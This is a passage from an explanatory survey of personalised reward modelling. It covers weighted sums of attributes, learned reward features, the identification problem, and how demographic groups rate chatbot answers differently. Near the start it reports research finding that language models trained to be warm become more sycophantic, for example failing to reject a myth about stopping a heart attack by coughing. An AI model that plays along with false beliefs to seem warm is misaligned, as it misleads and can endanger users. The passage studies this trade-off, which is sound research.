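Ibrahim and colleagues give reasons why the Oxford results could overstate or understate the effect in products. Companies may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine emotion with a factual question may be rare in practice. But the team trained its models on ordinary conversations, and companion apps may use far more intimate ones. A more direct check would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions at all three warmth settings, with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs, and compare the error rates. OpenAI could also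 run its existing Model Spec test scenarios at each setting.

### Warmth without a setting for correctness

The weighted sum exists to handle trade-offs, so a trade-off between warmth and correctness doesn't by itself refute it. The problem is that ChatGPT's users can ask for more warmth but can't set how much accuracy they would give up for it. The loss of accuracy also varies with the conversation. In the Oxford experiments it was largest when users were sad, which is when many people would want a warmer reply.

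Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether coughing will stop a heart attack. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that one of the warm models failed to reject this myth clearly. The table scores three invented replies, with weights of 0.8 on warmth and 0.2 on correctness.

| Reply | Warmth | Correctness | Weighted total |
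|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user and plays along with the myth | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Comforts the user, rejects the myth and says to call an ambulance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Bluntly rejects the myth and says to call an ambulance | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The weighted sum picks the reply that plays along. A system could instead require a correctness score of at least 0.9 and then choose the warmest reply that qualifies, the second one. This is close to the Model Spec's approach, which lets users change the tone freely but protects truthfulness from unannounced changes.

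A minimum like this helps only if the model can write the second reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They leave open whether either approach can preserve both warmth and accuracy.

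## Learning the attributes from people's choices

NVIDIA chose the attributes that its raters scored, and OpenAI chose the ones that ChatGPT's users can adjust. Developers can instead train a model to find features that explain why people choose differently. Such a model can predict a new person's choices better than a pooled model, but someone still has to work out what its features mean.

### The reward-feature model

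Barreto and colleagues call their version of the weighted sum the reward-feature model. It learns both the features and each person's weights from pairwise comparisons. Besides the comparisons, it needs only an anonymous tag for the rater who made each choice.

The first stage uses many comparisons from many raters. The team replaced the last layer of a language model with several outputs, one for each feature, and gave every rater a list of weights. For each comparison, the system combines the two answers' feature scores using that rater's weights, then adjusts both the network and the weights to make the recorded choice more likely. Suppose some raters usually pick the shorter answer and others the longer one. A single shared score can't predict both groups' choices, but a feature that tracks length can if one group has a negative weight on it and the other a positive weight. Nobody has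 to specify length as a feature, and the raters don't have to explain their choices.

The second stage begins when a new person arrives. Developers freeze the network, the person compares a few pairs of answers, and logistic regression finds that person's weights. With 32 features, the regression has to find only 32 numbers, compared with about 2 billion in the network, and it can't get stuck on a poor solution.

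#### More raters or more comparisons

Twenty raters might by chance include nobody who dislikes jokes, and asking the same twenty more questions won't change that. Barreto and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their bound limits how far a model's average penalty on its training data can differ from its average penalty across the whole population. Apart from a smaller term, it is proportional to

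√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. V_within measures how much the penalty varies between one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average penalty varies between people. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks only the first term, so some error always remains if the number of raters is fixed. The table applies the full formula to an invented case where V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the bound holds with 95% probability.

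| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

For a given number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But the bound applies to a model fixed in advance, so on its own it is a poor guide to training a reward-feature model. If every rater made only one choice, almost any feature could fit all the data, because the system could give each rater a positive or negative weight to match that choice. A second bound, for models fitted to the data, allows a larger error when the model is more flexible. In practice, training needs many raters and several comparisons from each.

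### Tests on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues used simulated users to control how much the users disagreed. They wrote programs to score answers on 13 attributes. Some were simple, such as length, average word length and the proportion of vowels. Others depended on grammar or meaning, such as the proportion of adverbs or of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each simulated user liked or disliked each attribute with equal strength, which allows 8,192 different users. Users always picked the answer with the higher total.

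The model was trained without these 13 scores. In the main setting, it learned 32 features from the choices 60 simulated raters made between pairs of answers in UltraFeedback, then adapted to 500 new users. Each user had a 70% chance of liking any given attribute, so tastes overlapped but rarely matched exactly.

| Comparisons from each new user | Correct predictions on other pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
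| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model built on the same language model was right 62.6% of the time. A new user would therefore have been better off with the pooled model after five or fewer comparisons, but ten were enough to make personal weights worthwhile.

The rater tags also mattered. When the team kept the pooled model's internal features and fitted a new last layer to each user's ten comparisons, accuracy was only 62.9%. The pooled model had been trained without tags showing who made each choice, and its features apparently didn't capture how users differed.

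Prompting a language model with a user's past choices worked even less well. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024, performed at about chance level with ten examples in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models applied their own standards instead of using the examples, and those standards have little to do with vowels or adverbs. To check, they simulated a user whose choices depended only on GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. Gemini predicted 63.4% of this user's choices without examples and 62.0% with ten, so the examples didn't help there either. Newer models may make better use of examples.

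The team also used the reward-feature model to choose among up to 40 answers that other language models had written. Users preferred its choice to the pooled model's more often than the reverse, and its lead grew with the number of answers.

Most of the weighted sum's assumptions are true by design in these simulations. The 13 attributes cover everything the users care about, all users agree on the scores, and each user's preferences are exactly a weighted sum of those scores. The users also never make mistakes or change their minds. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover this structure from a small number of choices, but it can't establish that real people's preferences have it.

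#### Reward models in place of people

A second experiment used no predefined attributes. Existing reward models trained on human preferences took the place of people, with eight used on the UltraFeedback dataset and ten on PersonalLLM. In each round, one served as the new user and the others as the raters. With 50 comparisons from the new user, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases.

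This is still weak evidence about individuals, because each reward model reflects the average preferences of many people. The reward models also agreed so often that Barreto and colleagues removed every pair of answers on which two or fewer models differed from the majority. Personal weights can help most on the contested pairs that remained, so the gain on ordinary pairs would probably be smaller. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with the individual people whose preferences the models reflect, because averaging hides some of their differences. They may be right, but individuals are also less consistent than a reward model, which always gives the same answer the same score.

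### Tests on real raters

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently proposed almost the same model and tested it on real people's choices. LoRe differs mainly in requiring each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. A person who dislikes long answers can't have a negative weight on length, so the model has to learn a separate feature that favours short answers.

| Dataset | New people | Comparisons used to fit each person's weights | Pooled model | LoRe |
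|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM conversations | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

The gain on Reddit depended on how much data was used to learn the shared features. The table gives the result with 150 comparisons from each training rater. With 100 comparisons each, the pooled model fell to 60.0%, while LoRe fell only to 66.2%.

The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprising, since five comparisons weren't enough to beat the pooled model in Barreto and colleagues' simulation. LoRe may have done better because it limits the weights, which prevents extreme values when data is scarce, and because it started from the internal features of a strong existing reward model. PRISM's participants held live conversations, so the choices used for fitting and testing may also concern similar topics, which could account for some of the gain.

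These results are the best evidence here that learned features help with real disagreement, but they cover only choices between existing answers. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers using an old dataset can't ask the same people about newly written answers.

### Prototypes and principal components

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person by an ideal point instead of a list of weights. In one version, a neural network places answers in a space, and people prefer the answer closer to their ideal point. This can represent someone who wants a specific amount of an attribute, which a linear weight can't.

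PAL learns a few shared prototypes and treats each person as a mixture of them, which avoids learning every ideal from scratch. In a simplified example, one prototype is an ideal length of 100 words and another is 500. A person who is 70% the first and 30% the second wants 220 words. No mixture of the two gives 800 words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for people who fall outside the range of its prototypes.

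In Chen and colleagues' main experiment on text, PAL predicted new users' choices with 91.6% accuracy from only ten comparisons, while an earlier personalised method reached about 55%. But the preferences in this version of the Reddit data were artificial: a majority always wanted the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. On real choices between images, a single prototype was enough to beat the previous best model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, arguing that strict rating instructions make raters apply the instructions' criteria instead of their own. NVIDIA's worked examples and filters for HelpSteer2 probably had a similar effect.

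#### Finding features without rater tags

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for features in comparisons pooled across people. Their decomposed reward models start with a language model's internal representation of each answer, a list of 2,048 or more numbers. For every comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward, and a handful of examples determines the rewards' weights for a new user.

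They tested the method on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which the better answer depends on a stated attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. Five examples per attribute raised accuracy to 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for a single-score model built on the same small language model. But random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, about 70% of the gain. With a larger language model, the best random directions achieved about a third of the gain. A set of features can therefore adapt well to new preferences even when nobody chose them to mean anything.

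These results seem to conflict with Barreto and colleagues' finding that features learned without rater tags didn't help. The results may differ because the studies tested different preferences. A pooled model would probably learn to represent humour and rigour, which influence many ordinary choices, but would be less likely to represent vowels.

### The identification problem

Even perfect predictions would not establish what a feature means. Let φ be the list of an answer's feature scores and w a person's list of weights. Take any matrix A that mixes the features in a way that can be undone, and apply the inverse transpose of A to the weights:

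φ′ = Aφ and w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The total stays the same for every person and every answer:

w′ᵀφ′ = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = wᵀφ

Every predicted choice therefore stays the same too, so no number of comparisons can show which version is correct. The earlier example, which replaced detail and caution with thoroughness and boldness, is one such case.

The problem affects weights even when a feature is named correctly. Suppose people's choices depend on correctness and warmth, but the model learns "correctness plus warmth" as its first feature and warmth alone as its second.

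| Person | Weights on correctness and warmth | Weights on the model's two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.6 |

Person 1 likes warmth a little, but their second weight in the model is negative, which looks like a strong dislike. The negative weight only cancels some of the warmth that the first feature already includes. Person 2 cares equally about both attributes but looks indifferent to warmth in the model.

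This does no harm if the system only has to pick an answer for each person, but it is a problem when someone wants to interpret the weights, compare two groups or attach a slider to a feature. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding agreed attributes, such as safety and factuality, alongside the learned features. That would give the scores for those attributes a fixed meaning, but their weights could still be misleading if a learned feature overlapped with them, just as the second column of weights is misleading about warmth.

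Some methods narrow the possibilities by adding rules. Principal component analysis requires directions at right angles, ordered by how much the data vary along them, which usually leaves only the sign of each direction open. But this choice is a convention, and what people care about may not lie at right angles. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out many alternatives but not all. For example, if everyone's weights on two features lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the model could replace the features with an 80-20 mixture and a 20-80 mixture, and everyone's new weights would still meet both requirements.

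### Training experts to differ

Training can also reward a model for keeping its features distinct. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (June 2026), Wang, Mu and colleagues examined the effect of this on mixture-of-experts reward models, described earlier, in which a router weights unnamed experts. They kept the architecture and data the same and added three terms to the training objective. The first encourages the router to use only a few experts for each prompt, the second encourages it to use all the experts across many prompts, and the third penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together.

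The controlled test used comparisons from Reddit forums in four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models didn't see these labels in training. After training, the team labelled each of the five experts with the most common category among the validation prompts where that expert received the most weight. An expert's purity is the proportion of its top 50 test prompts that belong to its category. In a second test, the team trained larger sets of experts on general preference data, then adapted only the router to each of seven RPR attributes, using 50 examples per attribute.

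| Measure | Conventional experts | Experts trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Purity, controlled test | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, controlled test | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy, general data | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| RPR accuracy before adapting | 43.9% | 46.3% |
| RPR accuracy after adapting | 53.5% | 72.1% |

The new training goal cost 2 to 3 points of accuracy in the controlled test, compared with two conventional versions, and about 1 point on general data. In return, adapting to an attribute gained 25.8 points instead of 9.6. The conventional experts scored answers so similarly that moving weight between them changed little. (ArmoRM, with its named attributes, gained less than a point.)

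The size of the gain partly reflects how badly the models started. Before adaptation, the improved version chose correctly on only about 30% of pairs for three attributes: linguistic creativity, humour, and creativity and originality. Reversing all its choices would have scored about 70% on each. Adapting the router raised the scores to 74%, 81% and 60%, which is better than reversal for the first two attributes but worse for the third. The advantage over conventional experts also depended on the data. When both versions trained on votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers, they gained 21.8 and 16.4 points, and their final scores were within half a point of each other.

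Purity is also easy to misread, because a pure expert specialises in a type of request rather than a quality of answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people may value different things for different tasks. But the link between tasks and attributes can be odd. When the model adapted to "innovativeness", the expert for questions with a factual error, a fallacy or an absurd premise gained the most weight. Someone who wanted more innovative answers would have trouble working out that this was the expert to adjust.

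### Naming features afterwards

Researchers often name a learned feature by collecting the examples where it is strongest and asking a language model what they have in common. They often combine this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active. Each entry is more likely than one of the original numbers to correspond to one recognisable idea. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used GPT-4o to write the descriptions because there were too many features for people to read. Feature 60427, for example, was described as covering ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

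In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to describe preference datasets. Their method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its raters express. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, the choices can't show who likes formality. They studied seven datasets and found a small number of features that people can interpret.

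A convincing name can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues adopted a check from Movva and colleagues, in which a language model labels new prompts by whether they fit an expert's description. The researchers then correlate these labels with the weights that the expert receives. A perfect description would score 1. Experts trained to differ averaged 0.38, compared with 0.29 for conventional ones. One description, about technical advice and software design, scored −0.19, so the expert tended to receive less weight on prompts that fitted its description.

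Passing this check would show only that the name fits the examples. If warm answers in the data also tend to agree with the user, "warmth" and "agreement" may both describe the feature well. For a stricter test, researchers could rewrite answers to be warmer without agreeing more, then to agree more without being warmer, and see which change raises the feature's score. To test personal weights, they would also need to show both versions to people with high and low weights on the feature and check whether their preferences differ as predicted.

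Even imperfect names for attributes help people notice preferences that they might not want a model to learn. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. On another dataset, Community Alignment, they made predictions more accurate by learning separate weights for each rater on subjective features.

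One of the two remedies overrules raters' choices and the other accommodates them, so somebody has to decide which features are subjective enough for personal weights. Barreto and colleagues likewise want data collectors to distinguish genuine disagreement about subjective matters from denial of facts or departures from widely shared ethical norms. A preference for bullet points is easy to classify, but a vote against a refusal could come from someone who wants toxic content or from someone whose harmless question the model declined to answer.

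## When groups score the same attribute differently

The weighted sum assumes that people disagree about how much caution matters, not about how cautious an answer is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that psychologists distinguish these two sources of disagreement. People with the same evidence can weigh it differently, or they can judge by different criteria.

### How groups rated chatbot answers

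In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five attributes: toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, and helpfulness. Everyone first read the same definitions, which described toxicity, for example, as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. Each person rated five answers from a pool of 1,761, scoring every attribute on a five-point scale of agreement, which produced 27,375 ratings.

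The team used regression to estimate how ratings varied with gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. The table lists the statistically significant differences. The last column gives the share of a group that would agree that the attribute is present in an answer if exactly half of the comparison group agreed.

| Attribute | Group | Compared with | Odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
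| Toxicity | Men | Women | −18% | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men | Women | −21% | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | +27% | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants | +44% | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives | Liberals | +28% | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black participants | White participants | +58% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | −41% | 37% |

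Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would, a smaller gap than "18% less toxic" suggests.

These results are probably not due to chance. Of the 70 comparisons in the regressions, fewer than one should reach a p-value of 0.01 by luck, but all seven in the table do. A general habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't explain the results either, because Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants for emotional awareness and sensitivity but nearly the same ratings for toxicity and bias.

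### Which differences in scores matter

A group can be stricter than another about an attribute without causing any trouble for a weighted sum. Suppose φ(x, y) is the shared caution score of answer y to prompt x, and group B's own score is

φ_B(x, y) = a + b · φ(x, y) + e(x, y)

- **a** is general strictness. It cancels when the system compares two answers.
- **b** is how widely the group spreads its scores. It works like a weight: a group with b = 0.5 chooses as if it cared half as much about caution.
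- **e** is disagreement about particular answers. It can change the group's ranking in ways that no weight can reproduce.

(General strictness does matter if a system requires a minimum score or lets people request a level, because the same number then sets a different standard for each group.)

A variation on the fasting example shows the damage e can do. Both groups now weight detail and caution equally, and they disagree only about the single warning in answer 1. Group A finds the warning clear and scores the answer 0.8 on caution, while Group B finds it vague and scores the answer 0.2.

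| Scores used | Answer 1: detail, caution | Answer 2: detail, caution | Total for answer 1 | Total for answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Group B's | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Group A prefers answer 1 and group B prefers answer 2, although their priorities are identical. A system that uses the pooled scores can explain group A's choice with equal weights. To explain group B's choice, it needs a caution weight w that satisfies

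0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w < 0.4(1 − w) + 0.8w

which means w must be above 0.625. The system therefore concludes that group B cares more about caution than group A does.

Now take a new pair of answers that both groups score alike. The first scores 0.9 on detail and 0.3 on caution, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. Group B prefers the first, by 0.60 to 0.55, but any caution weight above 0.571 favours the second, so the system predicts the wrong choice. More comparisons from group B won't fix this, because no single weight fits both of the group's choices.

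Real raters can differ in how much their scores vary, as well as in how strict they are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), one rater of mental health answers gave 92% of them a 2 out of 5 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. Another used 3, 4 and 5. When the second rater gave a 4, the strict rater gave a 2 in 96% of cases. The strict rater was consistent, but b is close to zero because nearly all of their scores were 2. A shared boundaries score that varied from answer to answer would describe differences that the strict rater hardly saw.

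The regressions by Ali and colleagues estimate average differences between groups across many answers, and these differences mostly reflect a. The regressions are good evidence that groups apply different standards, but they don't show that two groups would rank a pair of answers differently.

### Training models on one group's ratings

A second experiment comes closer to testing this. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate models on different groups' ratings of one attribute at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

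| Models compared | Attribute | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The first difference is about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Since each model learned from ratings of a single attribute, differences in how groups weight the attributes can't be the cause. The team found the same effects across seven base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. But all seven learned from the same ratings, so a quirk in one group's ratings would affect every model. Only 138 participants were Black and each rated five answers, so the models in that comparison learned from at most 690 ratings per group.

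The results also don't show which model serves a group better, because one judge scored them all. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberals did, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower. Those models might show more emotional awareness by conservatives' standards, but only conservative raters could confirm that.

#### Keeping disagreement in the training data

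The team also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table gives the average reduction compared with untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it makes models less safe. But averaging did almost as well, even though it merges everyone into one score. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 3, 3 and 5, the majority vote is 3, while the average rounds to 4 and reflects some of the strong objection. The benefit may therefore come from recording how strongly people object, and the experiment doesn't show that the trained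 model serves different groups any better. Keeping only unanimous ratings did poorly, which is evidence against filters like NVIDIA's, though it also left fewer examples to train on.

### How much group membership explains

The study's materials may have exaggerated the differences between groups. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from an uncensored model that the team sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy. Groups may differ less when scoring the tone of a recipe, for example. Each answer had only 3.1 raters on average, too few to compare two groups' scores for it. Participants never chose between answers or said how much each attribute mattered to them, so the data can't distinguish differences in how groups score attributes from differences in how they weight them.

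Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. A toxicity score for women would therefore average the ratings of many women who disagree, much as the pooled score does for all participants.

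Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, collected far more ratings per item. They had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. (The ratings concern requests, not answers, but people who disagree about how harmful a request is will probably also disagree about whether complying is worse than refusing.)

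Features of the prompts, such as a risk of harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much here, because most of the variation came from the prompts. They also found that some traits changed how much weight raters gave to particular harms, as political affiliation did for child harm. A weighted sum handles such differences less easily than differences in general strictness, but the effects were small.

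Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-5 predicted the other 50 with an average error of 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 points when given the group's average ratings instead. Part of this improvement may come from learning that someone habitually gives high numbers, which needn't affect what they prefer.

#### Differences that change direction

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders judged how toxic each post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. The direction of the difference therefore depends on which group a post is about, so lowering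 all outsider ratings would move those for posts about Asian people further from the members' ratings.

Some of the 27.5% is chance, because three people are a small sample. If every rater in both groups had a 30% chance of calling a post toxic, the majority of three raters from one group would disagree with the majority of three from the other on 34% of such posts.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the two groups can have identical average ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore analysed polarization comment by comment in four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. Their measure is 0 when ratings cluster around one value and 1 when they form separate, equally high peaks.

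Ethnicity and gender were the most consistent influences, but most effects were modest. On a scale from −1 to 1, 16 of the 21 statistically significant values were within 0.14 of zero. In the two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers grouped the raters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that the relevant groups were missing from such small samples. In the datasets with 70 or more raters per comment, there was always some group of raters who agreed, but this is weak evidence for a meaningful social group because it is easy to find three people who agree among 70. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 raters per comment are enough to link polarization to groups reliably.

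### Evidence that people see the same qualities

The best evidence for shared scores comes mainly from language models. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of an attribute. This figure excludes two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. Comparisons are a better test than ratings here because a judge's general strictness doesn't affect them.

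Cao and colleagues then estimated attribute weights from each model's overall choices. The weights predicted those choices with about 82% accuracy, whether the attribute judgments came from the same model or from a common set. The weights still differed between models. For these judges, using shared attribute scores with separate weights worked about as well as using each model's own scores.

A small test with people gave a similar result. On 21 pairs of answers that had divided the models, seven raters agreed 57.6% of the time about which answer was better and 92.8% of the time about attributes. But the researchers selected the pairs and checked only two or three attributes for each. Seven people also can't represent groups that disagree, and language models may judge answers more similarly than people do because they learn from similar text.

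The average also hides low agreement on some attributes. When models preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

The PRISM data also suggest that people partly agree on which models are, say, creative or factual. In those data, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found a link between people's priorities and what they reward when it measured each attribute by how other participants had rated each model on it. The link did not appear with automatic text measures of the attributes, so a shared score may work only if it captures what people perceive.

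These findings are compatible with those of Ali and colleagues, because two people can set different standards for rudeness and still agree about which of two answers is ruder. For a direct test, researchers could ask members of several groups to score the same answers and choose between them. The researchers could then check whether shared scores, weighted separately for each group, predict each group's choices as well as the group's own scores do.

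### A separate scorer for each group

If groups do rank answers differently on an attribute, developers could give each group its own scores as well as its own weights:

r(g, x, y) = Σₖ w(g, k) · φ(g, k, x, y)

In the fasting example, this predicts every choice correctly. But each group now needs enough data to train a scorer, not just enough to estimate a few weights. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters to produce one set of scores.

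The benefit may also be small. Suvarna and colleagues trained three versions of a toxicity detector and tested them against the judgments of people in the targeted groups. The version trained on those groups' ratings was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the version trained on everyone's ratings and 72.3% for the version trained on outsiders' ratings. The difference between the first two is about two of the 669 test posts.

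Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total. At the same rate, 20 raters for each of their 1,761 answers would cost about $39,000, so money isn't necessarily the main obstacle. The harder problem is that people belong to several groups at once. Splitting them in two by gender, by politics and by ethnicity already makes eight groups, and people within each group would still disagree a lot.

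Modeling individuals instead of groups needs more data than most people provide. With PRISM's median of six conversations per person, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* could estimate even personal weights only poorly. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11. LoRe gained much more on the same dataset, perhaps because it learned its features, but it still used the same features for everyone.

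#### What the attribute names would still mean

Separate scorers also make weights harder to interpret. Group B's choice of answer 2 is equally consistent with a caution weight of 0.7 on pooled scores and with equal weights on the group's own scores. Developers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so they would have to ask group members to rate caution directly. Even then, a weight of 0.5 on caution would refer to something different for each group, so comparing or averaging the groups' weights would make little sense. If the scorers can differ without limit, each group in effect has its own reward model, and the models share only the names of the attributes.

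*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) warns of a similar problem with the vocabulary of alignment. An empty signifier is a word that everyone can endorse because it has no fixed meaning. The paper argues that vague terms let one group's meaning, often a Western one, pass for a universal one. A pooled toxicity score carries this risk if most of its raters come from one culture. Separate scorers avoid the risk, but groups may then use the same word for different things.

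Kirk and colleagues want developers to state which qualities their data measures, how they define them, and how designers, raters and users influenced the result. This would make disagreements easier to find, but it wouldn't remove them. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues all read that toxicity includes disrespect, and they still had to decide what counts as disrespectful. (Who should write the definitions is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

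A better list of attributes can sometimes solve the problem. In the fasting example, group B gave answer 1 a low caution score because the answer's warning was vague. If developers replaced caution with the number of warnings and how specific they are, both groups might agree on the new scores and differ only in the weights, a difference that a weighted sum can handle. Developers would first have to ask group B why it gave the low score.

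Separate scorers are also wrong for some attributes, regardless of cost. The raters in *ModelCitizens* judged whether a post would hurt a particular group, so there is a case for using that group's scores for every reader, including those who see no harm. If two groups disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, separate correctness scorers would reward the system for telling each group what it already believes.

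## Community Alignment: preferences the sampled answers cannot reveal

To learn how much weight people give to different attributes, developers study their choices between answers, which are nearly always written by a language model. If the answers are all alike in some way, people's choices can't show how much that attribute matters to them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated how often this happens in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their project, run mostly at Meta and first published in July 2025, compared about 15,000 people with 21 language models. It also produced Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between answers that were deliberately made to differ.

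### Placing people and models on the same scales

The survey used two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, as opposed to reason, individual choice and acceptance of social change.
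- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security, with little trust in outsiders, as opposed to tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four answers. For 70% of the prompts, three of the answers represented the two ends and the balanced middle of one dimension, either traditional to secular-rational or survival to self-expression. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing a traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's score on each dimension was the average over their choices.

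The 21 models answered the same prompts freely. GPT-4o then judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on, and its judgments matched the team's labels 80% to 91% of the time.

In every country, people's scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

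The 41% probably exaggerates the gap. The main analysis excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, because that answer usually fell at the secular-rational or self-expression end, which gave people two ways to choose that end. But Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the analysis leaves out many people's preference for what the model already writes. When those choices are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, although a sizeable minority still leans towards survival values.

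Leaving out the default also leaves little data per person. Americans each saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so a person's two scores together are based on about five or six choices, while a model's scores average its answers to all the relevant prompts. Chance alone would therefore spread people's scores more widely than models' scores. But chance would not explain the finding that matters for training, that 21 models fall in the same corner.

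### Why missing variation hides a weight

Putting the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(Σₖ w(g, k) · [φ(k, x, y) − φ(k, x, y′)])

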